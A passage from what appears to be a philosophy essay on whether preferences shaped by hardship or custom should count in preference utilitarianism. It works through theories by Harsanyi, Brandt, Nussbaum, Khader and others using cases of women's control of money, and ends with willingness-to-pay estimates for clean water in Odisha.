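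Brandt called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy, and described it in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) as value-free. A person goes over the available information clearly and repeatedly. Nobody may influence her by prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, or by putting her into an artificial state such as relaxation. Her desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or result from it. Brandt then defined a person's good by her rational desires, and the basic principles of society by what fully rational people would support. As Nussbaum reports, he expected the treatment to remove desires that depend on four kinds of mistake:

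- False beliefs about facts, such as Meera's belief about fees.
- Generalisations from untypical examples, such as the aunt.
- Attitudes that a culture passes on and that direct experience would not have produced. Brandt's examples are aversions to collecting garbage and to marrying someone of another race, religion or nationality. He would probably include Meera's shame.
- Desires that early deprivation has exaggerated. Brandt cites a letter to an advice column about a man who grew up fatherless during the Depression. He became wealthy but still ate stale bread and bought second-hand clothes to save for his old age, which made his family unhappy. Meera's dread has a similar origin.

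If the treatment removes all four, she accepts the account by 4 units.

Railton's procedure avoids a problem that James Griffin noticed. If Griffin fully appreciated caviar he might want it, but giving him caviar now does him no good, because he has not acquired the taste. Railton therefore imagines a fully informed version of the person, who makes no mistakes in reasoning, and asks what this ideal adviser would want her actual self to want. Meera's adviser knows that the fees are low and that one aunt's case proves nothing. She may no longer feel shame or dread, but she is advising someone who would feel both. If she counts those feelings as harms, she will want Meera to refuse the account for now, although she may also want her to overcome her fear of having one.

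| What weighs with Meera | Uncorrected | Harsanyi, dread kept | Harsanyi, dread removed | Brandt | Railton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things she could buy | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Belief about fees | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The aunt's savings | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shame | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Dread | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Balance for the account | −3 | −1 | +1 | +4 | −1 |

Railton's answer also depends on the adviser's motives. Heathwood points out that an ideal adviser might despise her ignorant actual self and wish her ill. We could stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, but a benevolent adviser wants what is good for Meera, and the procedure was supposed to explain what that is.

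### Nussbaum's charge of hidden values

Nussbaum argues that Harsanyi and Brandt reach the conclusions they want only by relying on values they had claimed to do without. She complains that Harsanyi does not describe the state of mind he means, although her quotation of him omits his words about strong emotions. She thinks three of the women she discusses were in no fit state to choose. Vasanti was terrified of her husband and of having nowhere to go, Jayamma was used to thinking that men should control the money, and the wife in Tagore's story thought herself of little worth. To correct their preferences, Harsanyi would have to require freedom from fear, the absence of traditional hierarchy and a sense of one's own worth, which would take him far from the welfarism he started with.

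Nussbaum gives the example of videos made by SEWA, the organisation that lent Vasanti money. Poor women who see others like themselves employed as health workers gain the confidence to try something new, and we think their preferences have improved. But violent pornography can also change what women think of themselves, and nobody would call that a correction. Nussbaum thinks we tell the two apart because we already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good. A preference theorist can reply that SEWA's videos give women true information about what they can do, whereas pornography misleads them. That explains much of the difference, but not all of it, because a truthful film about contented, obedient wives might also make a viewer less ambitious.

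Harsanyi departs from welfarism more openly when he excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. If ten men would each gain 1 unit from tormenting a woman who would lose 5, their preferences outweigh hers even if everyone is fully informed. Harsanyi leaves the men's preferences out because he thinks utilitarian morality is based on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. Nussbaum takes this to show that Harsanyi's real concern is a Kantian ideal of a community of equals. Heathwood (2019) notes in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that it is unclear whether Harsanyi means that cruelty does the sadist no good, or only that society should not count the good it does him. On the second reading, Harsanyi can keep his account of welfare but must give up the claim that all welfare counts. He thought utilitarians needed a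 theory of which interests are legitimate, but left that for another occasion.

Excluding malicious preferences would not exclude that of Meera's husband, who may wish her no harm. To discount his preference, we would have to discount preferences about other people's business. In 1970 Sen proved that preference theorists who also value liberty are under pressure to do this. In his example, two neighbours, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like Lewd to read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

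Suppose that each man may decide what he himself reads. Then nobody's reading the book ranks above Prude's reading it, since Prude would rather not. Lewd's reading it ranks above nobody's reading it, since Lewd would like to. But both men prefer Prude's reading it to Lewd's. The ranking therefore goes in a circle:

Prude reads > Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads

One solution is to ignore each man's wishes about what the other reads, even though they agree. Nussbaum values this result because Sen reached it with the ordinary assumptions of welfare economics and no Kantian ideas. But the solution requires a view about which choices belong to whom. If we decide that Meera's wages are hers to control, we have already accepted something very similar to the property rights on Nussbaum's list.

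Nussbaum argues against Brandt that a treatment that removes everything people learn only from their culture would remove too much. An untutored child would feel no disdain for garbage collectors, but might also lack any aversion to cruelty, concern for the poor or love of free speech. Her argument is more convincing for free speech than for cruelty, since thinking vividly and often about a victim's pain might well produce an aversion to causing it. Brandt also treats intense concern about other people's attitudes as a mistake, because it rests on a false belief that those attitudes are crucially important to an adult. But how important they are depends on what a person values, so Meera's shame may be unfortunate without involving a factual error.

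Nussbaum also asks how Brandt can tell that a desire for money or love is exaggerated without a view of how much people should want. She thinks he hides the problem by choosing a case as strange as the rich man with his stale bread. Brandt can answer that a desire is exaggerated if it would shrink once the person understood its origin, which is a prediction that requires no theory of value. But then he cannot know in advance which desires will shrink, and he must accept whatever the test produces if it is to stay value-free. For example, Meera's dread might survive the treatment, and her wish for money of her own might not.

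Nussbaum's third example is Gary Becker, an economist who explained behaviour by people's preferences and beliefs. In his 1992 Nobel lecture, he said that women and minorities often invest too little in their education and training because other people have taught them to expect little of themselves. Employers' low opinion of a group can also be self-fulfilling. Nussbaum thinks Becker implicitly relies on a theory of justice when he calls these choices bad for the people who make them.

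Becker may not need a theory of the good. Suppose that training costs a woman 3 units and brings her 5 if employers judge her by her work, but only 1 if they assume that women are unskilled. If they assume this, she would lose 2 units by training, so she doesn't train, and employers keep meeting untrained women. She has made no mistake, and more information would not change her choice. A preference utilitarian can still object, because she would gain 2 units by training if employers judged her fairly. Becker needs more than this argument only if she has stopped wanting an education even on fair terms. Nussbaum allows, in a note, that a woman who underrates schooling as a means to a flourishing life may still have a general preference for such a life.

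### Whether procedural values are conditions of sound judgement

Harsanyi could require freedom from fear because frightened people judge badly, without claiming that such freedom is itself part of a good life. Nussbaum gives some evidence for this when she notes that oppressed women often say very different things in front of their oppressors than to people they trust. An interviewer who asks an oppressive husband to leave the room will get a more accurate answer from his wife, whatever the interviewer believes about liberty.

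One test of how far this defence extends is whether a condition also helps people judge well when nobody disagrees about values. Panic makes people worse at arithmetic, so a preference theorist may fairly insist on calm. A belief in her equal worth may give a woman the confidence to think for herself, but it also includes an opinion about whether she should have a say, which is the question she is supposed to answer. Calm alone is enough for Meera, who accepts the account once she knows the facts, has reasoned carefully and no longer feels dread, but a woman who felt 5 units of shame instead of 3 would still refuse it, just as calmly.

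Another difficulty is to explain why calm and information matter. We check a coat's colour in daylight to see the colour it has. But according to a passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, philosophers who appeal to informed responses usually think that those responses make things good rather than detect a goodness that was already there. So Harsanyi cannot say that Meera sees her good more clearly when she is calm. He can say instead that most people want the facts and time to think before an important decision, so the procedure follows standards they already accept. This answer is fairly good, but it does not cover someone who thinks that a decent wife should not ask such questions.

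Nussbaum concludes that any acceptable procedure will contain so many values that it becomes a substantive account of the good. As further evidence, she cites John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas and Jean Hampton, who build equality into their procedures for choosing principles and do not claim to be utilitarians. She also expects these procedures to recommend much the same goods as her own list. But two methods can usually agree and still differ in some cases. In those cases, someone who defines the good by informed preference has to accept what people want, whereas Nussbaum follows her list.

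### Lives that one person cannot compare

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the common belief that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about all of them at once. She denies that an ideal adviser could have this complete view of the options, as does Sobel (1994) in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits the adviser escapes play a large part in making us able to value things as we do.

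Suppose Meera's adviser has to compare a life in which Meera contentedly defers to her husband with one in which she runs a savings group. To know what both lives are like for Meera, the adviser must feel the ease of someone who has never thought of the money as her own and the pride of someone who is independent. It is hard to see how one person could feel both at once. If the adviser tries the lives in turn, the first will affect how she experiences the second, so the order might change her verdict.

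Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, illustrates the problem with the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life requires a different sort of character, so the choice is quite unlike one between two flavours of ice cream. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

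Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the objection applies only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theorist could require her to know only what she is capable of knowing. This weaker requirement is sensible, but it helps deprived people least. A woman who has never learned to read or left her village may be capable of knowing much less about other lives than her educated sister. The injustice that shaped her preferences would then also limit how far the procedure could correct them.

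Many decisions do not require comparing whole lives. Meera's adviser can compare having an account with not having one, and the women of Andhra Pradesh could compare clean water with dirty water. Sobel's and Rosati's objection is most serious for large reforms of the family, which change what people are like as well as what they have.

Rosati also doubts that we should do what our fully informed selves want. Suppose a man freely points out his friends' faults and doesn't care how they feel. To understand his options fully, his informed self must feel the friends' embarrassment, and will therefore want him to be kinder. But he may have no reason of his own to listen, much as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate dessert because an imaginary version of himself loves it. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's motives include ideals about what kind of person to be, even when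 these conflict with the person's other desires. If Meera already wishes she were bolder, her informed self's wish that she be bolder is one she shares. This reply does not apply to someone who has never had such an ideal.

### Where a desire came from

Some philosophers examine how a person's preference arose and leave her knowledge as it is. Elster discounts adaptive preferences in favour of autonomous ones, which a person has chosen or at least endorsed after reflection. Gerald Dworkin likewise asks people to examine where their desires came from, to make sure that they are not just the result of habit. In such a test, Meera would first learn that her shame came from her mother and her dread from her father's departure, and would then say whether she stands by the preference that resulted.

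Meera's preference fails the test if she has never thought about it, but passes if she thinks about it and concludes that her mother was right. The upbringing that produced the preference may also have produced that conclusion. The test also excludes many preferences that nobody objects to, since few people have examined why they like their native food or want to live near their families. Heathwood makes a similar objection to theories that count only desires a person wants to have. Unreflective people, animals and people with some mental disabilities may have no attitudes to their own desires, but their lives can still go well or badly.

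Removing a preference also does not supply another one. In the hundred-person society, if the subordinate people's preferences fail the test, the total for the old rules falls from 200 to 150, and the rules stay. If the dominant people's preferences fail as well, lawmakers have nothing left to count. To support reform, lawmakers need to know what the subordinate people would want instead, and they cannot learn this from an autonomy test. Nussbaum adds that examining tradition and planning one's own life is itself an ideal, and that neither Elster nor Dworkin considers it a minor adjustment to utilitarianism.

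### What attracts a person

Heathwood rejects both full information and autonomy as requirements. He counts a desire towards welfare only if it is what he calls a genuine attraction, meaning that its object appeals to the person and she looks forward to it with some pleasure or enthusiasm. He contrasts this with behavioural desire, the sense in which anyone who does something voluntarily wants to do it. A man who longs for a walk but goes with a sinking heart to comfort a depressed acquaintance has only a behavioural desire to make the visit.

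The restriction deals with several cases that trouble preference theorists. Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees, although he doesn't enjoy it or care about the result. A theory that counts behavioural desires implies that turning on each radio does him some good. A smoker who spends a miserable month not smoking does what he most wants, in the behavioural sense, every day. Heathwood can say that the month was bad for him, however much it helped him later.

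Heathwood's theory also gives Baber a reason she lacked for treating a moral code differently from a wish to avoid pain. A woman may choose to obey her husband because she thinks it is right, though obedience does not appeal to her and the beating horrifies her. On this theory, her choice of obedience does not make her better off. Heathwood's earlier survey contrasts such grudging obedience to an ideal with enthusiastic acceptance of it, which does count toward well-being.

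This helps much less with people who have come to feel what they were brought up to feel. Heathwood accepts that guilt and shame involve real aversion and so affect how well someone's life goes. Meera's belief that she ought to hand over her wages doesn't count by itself, but any shame she would feel at keeping them does, as does any pride in handing them over. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* proposes a similar account, on which a desire counts if and because something about its object attracts the person. This account would also count a woman's desire for her role if she finds the role attractive.

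Heathwood considers whether his restriction excludes anything it should keep. He imagines a being that plays chess to win but feels no enthusiasm for winning and doesn't mind losing. He thinks winning does it no good, and that we suppose otherwise only because we picture a character like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. A more practical problem is that choices no longer show what is good for people, since people can choose things that don't attract them. Economists would have to find out how people feel about their options, and a woman resigned to her situation may have little enthusiasm for anything.

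### The dilemma for preference utilitarians

If preference utilitarians count Meera's actual preference, they must approve of an arrangement she accepts because of how she grew up, which is the charge of status quo entrenchment. If they correct her preference enough to reach a different answer, they count a preference that she does not have and might never recognise as hers. This is awkward because they chose their theory to let people's own wants decide. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) asks why anyone should care about her own good if it need not be connected to what moves her.

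Nussbaum accepts the dilemma and starts from a list of goods, which she supports with informed desire. Richard Posner, an American judge who had long used preference satisfaction to assess the law, came to a similar conclusion about utilitarianism. In a passage Nussbaum quotes, he called preference-based economic thought "a potential menace to basic liberties". He thought our liberal intuitions were as deep as our utilitarian ones, so he refused to let preferences override liberty, though he did not adopt a list of capabilities.

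Harsanyi and Brandt deny that correcting preferences requires abandoning what people want. Harsanyi said he could distinguish rational from irrational wants by appealing only to the person's own preferences. He is right about Meera's mistakes about fees and her aunt, since she would drop both for reasons she already accepts. He also has a reasonable case for removing her dread. Her shame is the real problem, because his procedure might not remove it, and Brandt can guarantee its removal only by treating her values as errors. Baber avoids the dilemma by denying that many deprived people have preferences like Meera's.

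Heathwood thinks that actual desires need no such correction. *The problem of defective desires* (Heathwood 2005) defends the uncorrected theory against examples of people who want what is bad for them, including people whose desires someone has artificially aroused. For the man with a cherry allergy, eating the pie is good in itself but bad on the whole, because the illness will frustrate so many of his later desires. Meera's refusal could be bad for her in the same way. Suppose that handing over her wages satisfies her by 3 units a month, or 36 over a year. If her son then falls ill and she has no money for medicine, she might lose 50 units, which would leave her 14 units worse off for the year.

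Heathwood can reach this result without correcting any preferences, but only because Meera still strongly wants something the arrangement denies her. If she had also learned not to expect medicine and stopped wanting it, his theory would imply a smaller loss or none. In his survey, he mentions adaptation among the remaining objections to the desire theory but does not answer it.

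## Whether preferences formed by hardship should count for less

Kamala, who is about sixty, lives near Meera. She has never voted or handled money, because her family taught her that both were men's business. When the kiln owner offers the women accounts of their own, she asks what an account is for, watches her neighbours use theirs for a year, and turns hers down. She isn't afraid of her husband and wouldn't be ashamed to accept. She likes her life and thinks money would be a nuisance. Baber expects most people to take a better option once it is available, but Kamala has refused one, and Harsanyi would find no mistake to correct. People like her may be rare, but a preference utilitarian still has to decide how much her preference should count.

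One answer is to give a preference less weight if hardship produced it. That rule would often hurt the people it was meant to protect. Suppose a widow who has learned to expect little wants a second blanket with a strength of 6, while a rich neighbour wants a concert ticket with a strength of 4. Hardship has shaped her wish, since a woman used to comfort would have asked for a heated house. If officials halve the weight of her wish, it counts for 3 and the neighbour gets his ticket. Critics of adapted preferences want to disregard the widow's acceptance of a cold house but not her wish for a blanket, so they need a way to tell the two apart.

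### Preferences that people stand by

Elster objected to preferences that change without the person choosing or noticing the change. The philosopher Ben Colburn refined this objection by focusing on covert influences, which work only as long as the person is unaware of them. The fox, for example, could hardly go on despising the grapes if he admitted that he despised them because he couldn't reach them.

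In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. In one of Bruckner's cases, a woman learns what really caused her liking for ice cream and goes on liking it. The cause may lie in her childhood, but her reason for buying ice cream can be that it tastes good, and learning the cause need not remove that reason.

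Bruckner had already argued that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. People's preferences about food and work depend heavily on what was available to them, and hardly anyone thinks those preferences are suspect. He would therefore let people act on an adapted preference if they would endorse it on reflection. He now adds that they must reflect on how the preference arose as well as on what it is for.

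Kamala passes this test. If someone tells her that her upbringing taught her to leave money to men, she agrees and says she is glad of it. How much reflection the test requires is less clear. If a moment's thought is enough, people could endorse preferences that contradict each other. If they must first know everything about the alternatives, Bruckner faces the objections that Sobel and Rosati raised against requiring full information.

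Even if Bruckner is right about Kamala, he has shown only that she has good reason to keep living as she does. Her four-year-old granddaughter has no opinion about money, and Kamala's endorsement of her own preferences is not a reason to raise the girl to share them.

### Whether the history of a preference matters

The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks the debate about adaptation is a distraction. He takes no position on whether the preferences in the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive.

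A comparison makes his claim plausible. Suppose Ingrid grew up rich in Oslo with every opportunity and, like Kamala, has no interest in money or politics and leaves both to her husband. If a lack of independence makes Kamala's life worse, it makes Ingrid's worse too. But if Ingrid's life is no worse for it, hardship alone cannot explain why Kamala's would be. A critic has to name some other fault in Kamala's preferences, such as ignorance or harm, and the preferences of people who have never known hardship can have the same fault.

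But the history of a preference can matter even if it makes no difference to the person's welfare. Kamala may be as well off as Ingrid, but her contentment does not excuse the people who kept her out of school. Sunstein made the same complaint about governments that justify laws by preferences those laws helped to create. Dorsey could answer that the problem is then the injustice, not the adaptation. This seems right, and it means that Kamala's preference still counts fully when we ask what is good for her.

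### Helping the miserable before the contented

In *Nussbaum*, a utilitarian critique of Martha Nussbaum's theory of justice, Stein (2009) accepts that ending oppression is less urgent when its victims have adapted to it. Many utilitarians would rather avoid this conclusion, and they could do so by arguing that adapted preferences are poorly informed, but Stein declines to make that argument.

Stein imagines two societies that deny women the vote, exclude them from desirable professions and take away their legal personhood when they marry. In one, the women are miserable. The government has violently suppressed their protests, and many try to emigrate. In the other, most women have adapted and there is far less discontent. If other countries can put pressure on only one of these governments, he thinks they should clearly help the miserable women first.

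Suppose that equality would raise women's welfare from 3 to 7 in the first society and from 6 to 7 in the second. Each woman then gains 4 in the first but only 1 in the second, so a utilitarian would give priority to the miserable women in the first. Stein complains that Nussbaum's theory does not clearly support this priority, since both groups fall below her thresholds. It might even favour the contented women, because her list includes the ability to feel justified anger, which they have partly lost. But he concedes in a note that the list also includes being able to avoid pointless pain, so a defender of Nussbaum could put the miserable women first too.

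Most people would probably agree with Stein about whom to help first, but his principle is harder to accept when it determines whether anyone helps at all. If other countries lose the equivalent of 2 units for each woman by putting pressure on a government, a utilitarian will help the first group but not the second. The second government will then escape pressure because it taught women to expect less.

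Stein also considers the more serious charge that utilitarians would endorse oppression because the victims lose little by it and the oppressors enjoy it. He replies that people can give up oppressing others much more easily than they can get used to being oppressed. The British are no less happy for having stopped persecuting Catholics, nor the French for having stopped persecuting Protestants. He concludes that, in the long run, the enjoyment of oppressing people counts for nothing and the victims' suffering is a net loss.

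Religious persecution is a convenient example because most persecutors gained little from it that they would later miss. A husband who has used his wife's wages and labour loses something useful when she keeps them, however tolerant he becomes. Stein's reply also depends on the victims' suffering, and Kamala does not suffer. He calls the idea of slaves who are happier in slavery a ridiculous extreme, and notes that Nussbaum does not go so far. She thinks it extremely likely that subordinate groups have never simply endorsed their position in any tradition. If they are right, a theory that fails only in Kamala's case may still be a good guide to policy.

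Some people would exclude the benefits of oppression from the start. Stein answers that we have to count a practice's benefits before we can call it oppressive. Wartime conscription takes away people's liberty and may kill them, but most people do not regard it as slavery because they think the benefits to society outweigh the burden. This is a fair point, though people might also accept conscription because the conscripts share in the benefits and have a say in the conscription laws.

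### The cost of ignoring how much people benefit

Nussbaum holds that a society must bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each central capability, whether or not they are content without it. Stein reads her as giving absolute priority to people below a threshold, so that no benefit to those above it can justify withholding help. He argues that her view can require vast spending for very small benefits.

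Many people will never reach a normal lifespan, whatever anyone spends on them, but another doctor or research project can nearly always improve their chances a little. Suppose a government could use $50 million either to extend one dying man's life by a week or to give ten thousand people who are above every threshold a year of further education. On Stein's reading, it must spend the money on the man, and it must spend the next $50 million on him too if that would give him another day. The economist Kenneth Arrow had warned of treatments that keep people barely alive and are "so expensive as to reduce the rest of the population to poverty".

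Absolute priority would not go that far, since people in poverty are below the thresholds too. But the government then has to choose between claims that are all below a threshold, and Stein objects that Nussbaum has no principle for choosing. Stein thinks that in practice she asks which choice would do more good, much as a utilitarian would.

Nussbaum says that thresholds should not be utopian, and that the state owes people only the social basis of health, not health itself. Stein replies that a threshold everyone could reach would have to be absurdly low, and that the social basis of health includes money, which a government could spend without limit. Nussbaum refuses to lower the threshold for people with severe disabilities because that would give governments an easy excuse to do too little for them.

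A capability theorist can avoid the problem by giving great but not absolute weight to people below the threshold. Sen does something like this when he calls equality "one consideration among many". The objection therefore counts against absolute priority, and a theorist who gives up that priority can still hold that Kamala's lack of education matters although she does not mind. But the theorist must then decide how much she would gain from opportunities she will never use, and if he decides she would gain nothing, he agrees with Stein about her.

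### Three ways to define an adaptive preference

Elster defines adaptive preferences by their origin. Nussbaum seems to define them by their content, though Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, observes that she relies on persuasive examples and never gives an explicit definition. Terlazzo uses Nussbaum's early work to reconstruct a definition that does not mention adaptation: a preference is adaptive if it fails to recognise the value of something on the list of central goods. A narrower version, which fits Nussbaum's examples better, also requires the preference to result from unjust deprivation.

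Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about international development, includes harm in her definition of adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she defines them as preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and that we would expect the person to give up in better conditions.

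A girl who gives up on being an opera singer has an adaptive preference if we define the term by origin, but not if we define it by content or harm. Ingrid has one only on the broad definition by content, and only if she sees no value in having money or a vote. Kamala has one by origin, and also by content if she too sees no value in having money or a vote. She probably does not have one in Khader's sense, because she kept her preference when her options improved. Khader could reply, though, that a year of watching her neighbours is not much of an improvement.

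If adaptive preferences are harmful by definition, we can't call Kamala's preference adaptive until we have shown that it harms her. It is easy to forget this and call her preference adaptive because hardship shaped it, then conclude that it must be bad for her. Defining adaptive preferences by their origin avoids this confusion because it leaves open whether they are bad.

Terlazzo has gone on to ask whether adapted preferences have to be bad for the people who hold them. In a later article, she argues that once someone has adapted, what she now prefers can be better for her than the alternative would be, but that she might still have done better to change in some other way. She thinks this holds on all the main theories of welfare. Suppose Kamala's welfare is 7 as things are and would be 5 if she had to manage her own money now, but would have been 8 if she had grown up wanting independence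 and had got it. Then it was bad for her to acquire her preference, but it would also be bad for her to have to live against it. (Comparing 7 with 8 requires a common zero, as in the hundred-person society.)

### Disabled people who do not wish to be otherwise

Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and some say they would not choose to be non-disabled. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, refers to growing evidence that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. This is hard to reconcile with the German and British panel studies, in which satisfaction fell when people became disabled and did not fully recover. But those studies reported averages, so many individuals could still have been doing well, and they did not cover the effects of being disabled from birth.

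In 2009 Elizabeth Barnes argued that Nussbaum's approach discredits disabled people who say they prefer to be disabled. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) sets out the argument. If physical disability is the lack of a central good, such as bodily health or the use of the senses, then a disabled life cannot be as good as an otherwise similar life without the disability, and someone who prefers the disabled life prefers the worse one. If she came to prefer it because she had no alternative, her preference is adaptive, and theorists may ignore it.

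But the preference they ignore is evidence about their first premise. If deaf people who say they flourish are right, then hearing is not essential to flourishing. If theorists count only the testimony of people who value everything on the list, however, no deaf person could persuade them to change it. A theorist who doubted all reports of contentment would have a similar problem, since she would believe disabled people only when they complained.

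Barnes would keep the idea of an adaptive preference, but only for preferences that result from social wrongs, such as a hostage's attachment to her captor. A gay man in a hostile society may have a harder life than he would if he were straight, but if he is glad to be gay, nobody should treat his gladness as a symptom of oppression. Barnes thinks that disability is likewise a fact about the person, not a distortion imposed by others. Her argument therefore does not defend Kamala's preference, which came from the customs around her.

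Begon replies that Barnes reads Nussbaum's list too strictly. A person can use her senses without having all five. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, described how touch gave her a sense of power and beauty. Deaf people often lack education and work, but mostly because hearing people designed schools and workplaces for themselves. So someone can value being deaf without rejecting anything on the list. Begon says the same of blindness and of most difficulties with movement, but not of chronic pain or severe paralysis, which take away central capabilities however well society treats people.

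She also separates two questions that are easily confused when a preference is called "adaptive": whether it is a poor guide to the person's interests, and whether it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A widow may prefer to go hungry so that her children can eat. Khader points out that this may be quite rational, since she loves them and they can support her later if they are well fed. Her preference is a good guide to her interests as things stand, but it is no reason for the state to give widows less food than widowers.

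In deciding what people are entitled to, Begon would disregard a person's preference about a capability if they formed it without having that capability. If a deaf man has never had a chance of meaningful work and now thinks such work unimportant, his opinion should not remove it from the list of entitlements. This does not imply that he is irrational. If he later gets the chance and still thinks such work unimportant, his opinion counts and can help to change the list.

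The test gives unclear results for someone who loses the use of his limbs at thirty and later decides that moving about is not essential to a good life. He formed this opinion when he could no longer move about, but he knows from experience what it is like. Mill would have considered him an unusually good judge. It is also odd to discount the opinion of someone severely paralysed from birth because he has never been able to move about, but not to discount the opinions of people who have never been paralysed. Begon thinks it would be wrong to discard a widely shared view about what matters only because people who have never had an opportunity do not value it. That is a reason for caution, but it favours the majority whether or not they know more.

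Her view also implies that if society removed the barriers that deaf people face, deafness would no longer involve the loss of any central capability, so nobody would be entitled to a cure. Some deaf people would not welcome this. A preference utilitarian would give the cure to those who want it enough to justify the cost and leave the others alone.

He cannot adopt Begon's distinction, however, because utilitarians think that what people should get depends on their interests. He can still explain the widow's case. She prefers to go hungry only because there isn't enough food for everyone, and would rather that she and her children all ate. But this explanation doesn't work for Kamala, who does not want more than she has.

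### Paternalism and respect

Critics have called Nussbaum's approach paternalistic because it sets aside some of people's preferences. She answers that the state would only secure opportunities, so Kamala could have an account and a vote but would not have to use either.

Terlazzo thinks this answers only half of the complaint. She distinguishes two kinds of respect we owe everyone. Primary recognition respect requires us to let people live by their own convictions, and Nussbaum provides for it by protecting opportunities. Secondary recognition respect requires us not to treat people's preferences as worthless because they conflict with an official list of goods. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum fails to show this second kind of respect in her treatment of adaptive preferences, even though Nussbaum tries in her later work to avoid imposing any one view of the good life.

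The charge of disrespect applies to fewer people than it may seem to. Begon contrasts a celibate monk, who values sexual opportunity but gives it up, with an asexual person who thinks the opportunity itself unimportant. If Kamala resembles the monk, she can turn down an account of her own and still agree with Nussbaum that women should be able to have one. They disagree only if Kamala thinks that no woman needs control of money. Nussbaum would then not count her opinion when choosing a constitution, whereas a utilitarian would count it, though other people's preferences might outweigh it. Many people would rather be outvoted than have their ballot ignored, so the charge has some force here.

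The charge of paternalism is weaker, though new opportunities can harm people who don't want them. If most wives in the village come to manage their own money, Kamala's husband may expect her to do so too, and her neighbours may think less of her way of life. But almost any reform affects people who would have preferred no change. If that made a law paternalistic, even a law that gave Kamala's neighbours accounts because they had asked for them would be paternalistic towards her.

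### Consulting the person

Khader agrees with Nussbaum that we need some account of flourishing to recognise a suspect preference, but she thinks suspicion is a reason to talk to the person, not to overrule her. If a woman appears to accept a deprivation, a development worker should ask what she values, what her options are and what she would lose by choosing differently. The two should then work out together whether anything needs to change. Khader believes that people tend to seek their own basic flourishing, so she expects harmful preferences to weaken as conditions improve.

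Three women who all seem to accept too little might give different answers. The hungry widow would say that her children come first and she would gladly eat if there were more food, so she needs food rather than advice. Meera might mention her shame and her dread of displeasing her husband, and might want help with both. Kamala would explain why she does not want an account, and the worker could leave and keep the offer open. Outsiders who only applied a definition might treat all three as victims of the same distortion. Khader especially warns them against mistaking a hard trade-off for a low opinion of oneself, or an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

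Terlazzo objects that Khader, like the early Nussbaum, relies on an account of what is objectively good for people. The worker wants to talk to Kamala rather than Ingrid's husband because Kamala's preference conflicts with that account. Khader can reply that consultation lets Kamala change the worker's mind, so the account is open to correction. That makes Khader's approach more respectful than one that rules out Kamala's opinion in advance. But Kamala and the worker do not meet as equals. If the worker's organisation also hands out loans, Kamala has a reason to say what she thinks the worker wants to hear.

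Khader's method suits an organisation that can talk at length with each woman it hopes to help. A legislature rewriting inheritance law has to make one rule for millions of people, many of them too young to have an opinion. It can ask Kamala whether she wants to own land, but it cannot decide from her answer alone whether her granddaughter should be able to.

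## Preference satisfaction as an objective for governments and AI systems

An official deciding which of a thousand villages should get clean water can't consult each villager as Khader's development worker would, so he needs something he can measure. Cost-benefit analysts put a money value on what people want, using either willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something she lacks, or willingness to accept, the least she would take in return for giving up something she has.

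### The measured value of clean water

Suppose clean water would do as much good for a poor household as for a rich one, but each rupee matters four times as much to the poor household. If the rich household would pay Rs 600 a month for the water, the poor one would pay only Rs 150, because it would have to buy less food. Now suppose the mother in the poor household has always seen children fall ill from well water and thinks this is a normal part of childhood. She expects clean water to do half as much good as it really would, so she would pay only Rs 75. If the supply costs Rs 100 a month per household, an analyst who compares willingness to pay with cost will approve it for the rich household and reject it for hers. The rejection results from her poverty and low expectations together, since she would have paid Rs 150 if she had expected the full benefit.

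The analyst can correct for poverty by giving more weight to poor people's money. If he multiplies the mother's Rs 75 by four, he gets Rs 300, which is enough to justify the supply. But he still counts the water as half as valuable to her household as to the rich one, so if he can afford to supply only one of them, he will choose the rich household.

*The Value of Clean Water* (Burlig, Jina and Sudarshan, 2026) measured what poor people would pay for clean water in an experiment with about 60,000 households in Odisha, one of India's poorest states. When a company offered home delivery of treated water at its normal price, about 1 per cent of households ordered any in a given month. In a randomly chosen group offered 90 per cent off, about 89 per cent did. Based on orders at different prices, the paper estimates that households were willing to pay an average of Rs 132 a month, or about 1.5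 per cent of a typical household's spending. The estimate ranges from Rs 68 to Rs 196, depending on what one assumes about demand between the tested prices.

Other households had a free allowance of 400 litres a month and received cash for every litre they did not order. At the highest rate, Rs 1.4 a litre, they still ordered about 300 litres and so gave up about Rs 420 a month. Their orders did not fall noticeably as the rate rose, so they would probably have given up even more money to keep the water.

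Nearly everyone in these villages wanted clean water, as Baber would expect, but an official who looked only at sales at the normal price would conclude that almost nobody did. Earlier researchers had reported very low values for clean water partly because they measured what people would pay for chlorine, which tastes unpleasant and takes effort to use. Burlig and colleagues calculate that one such estimate was one-fourteenth of theirs for the same amount of water.

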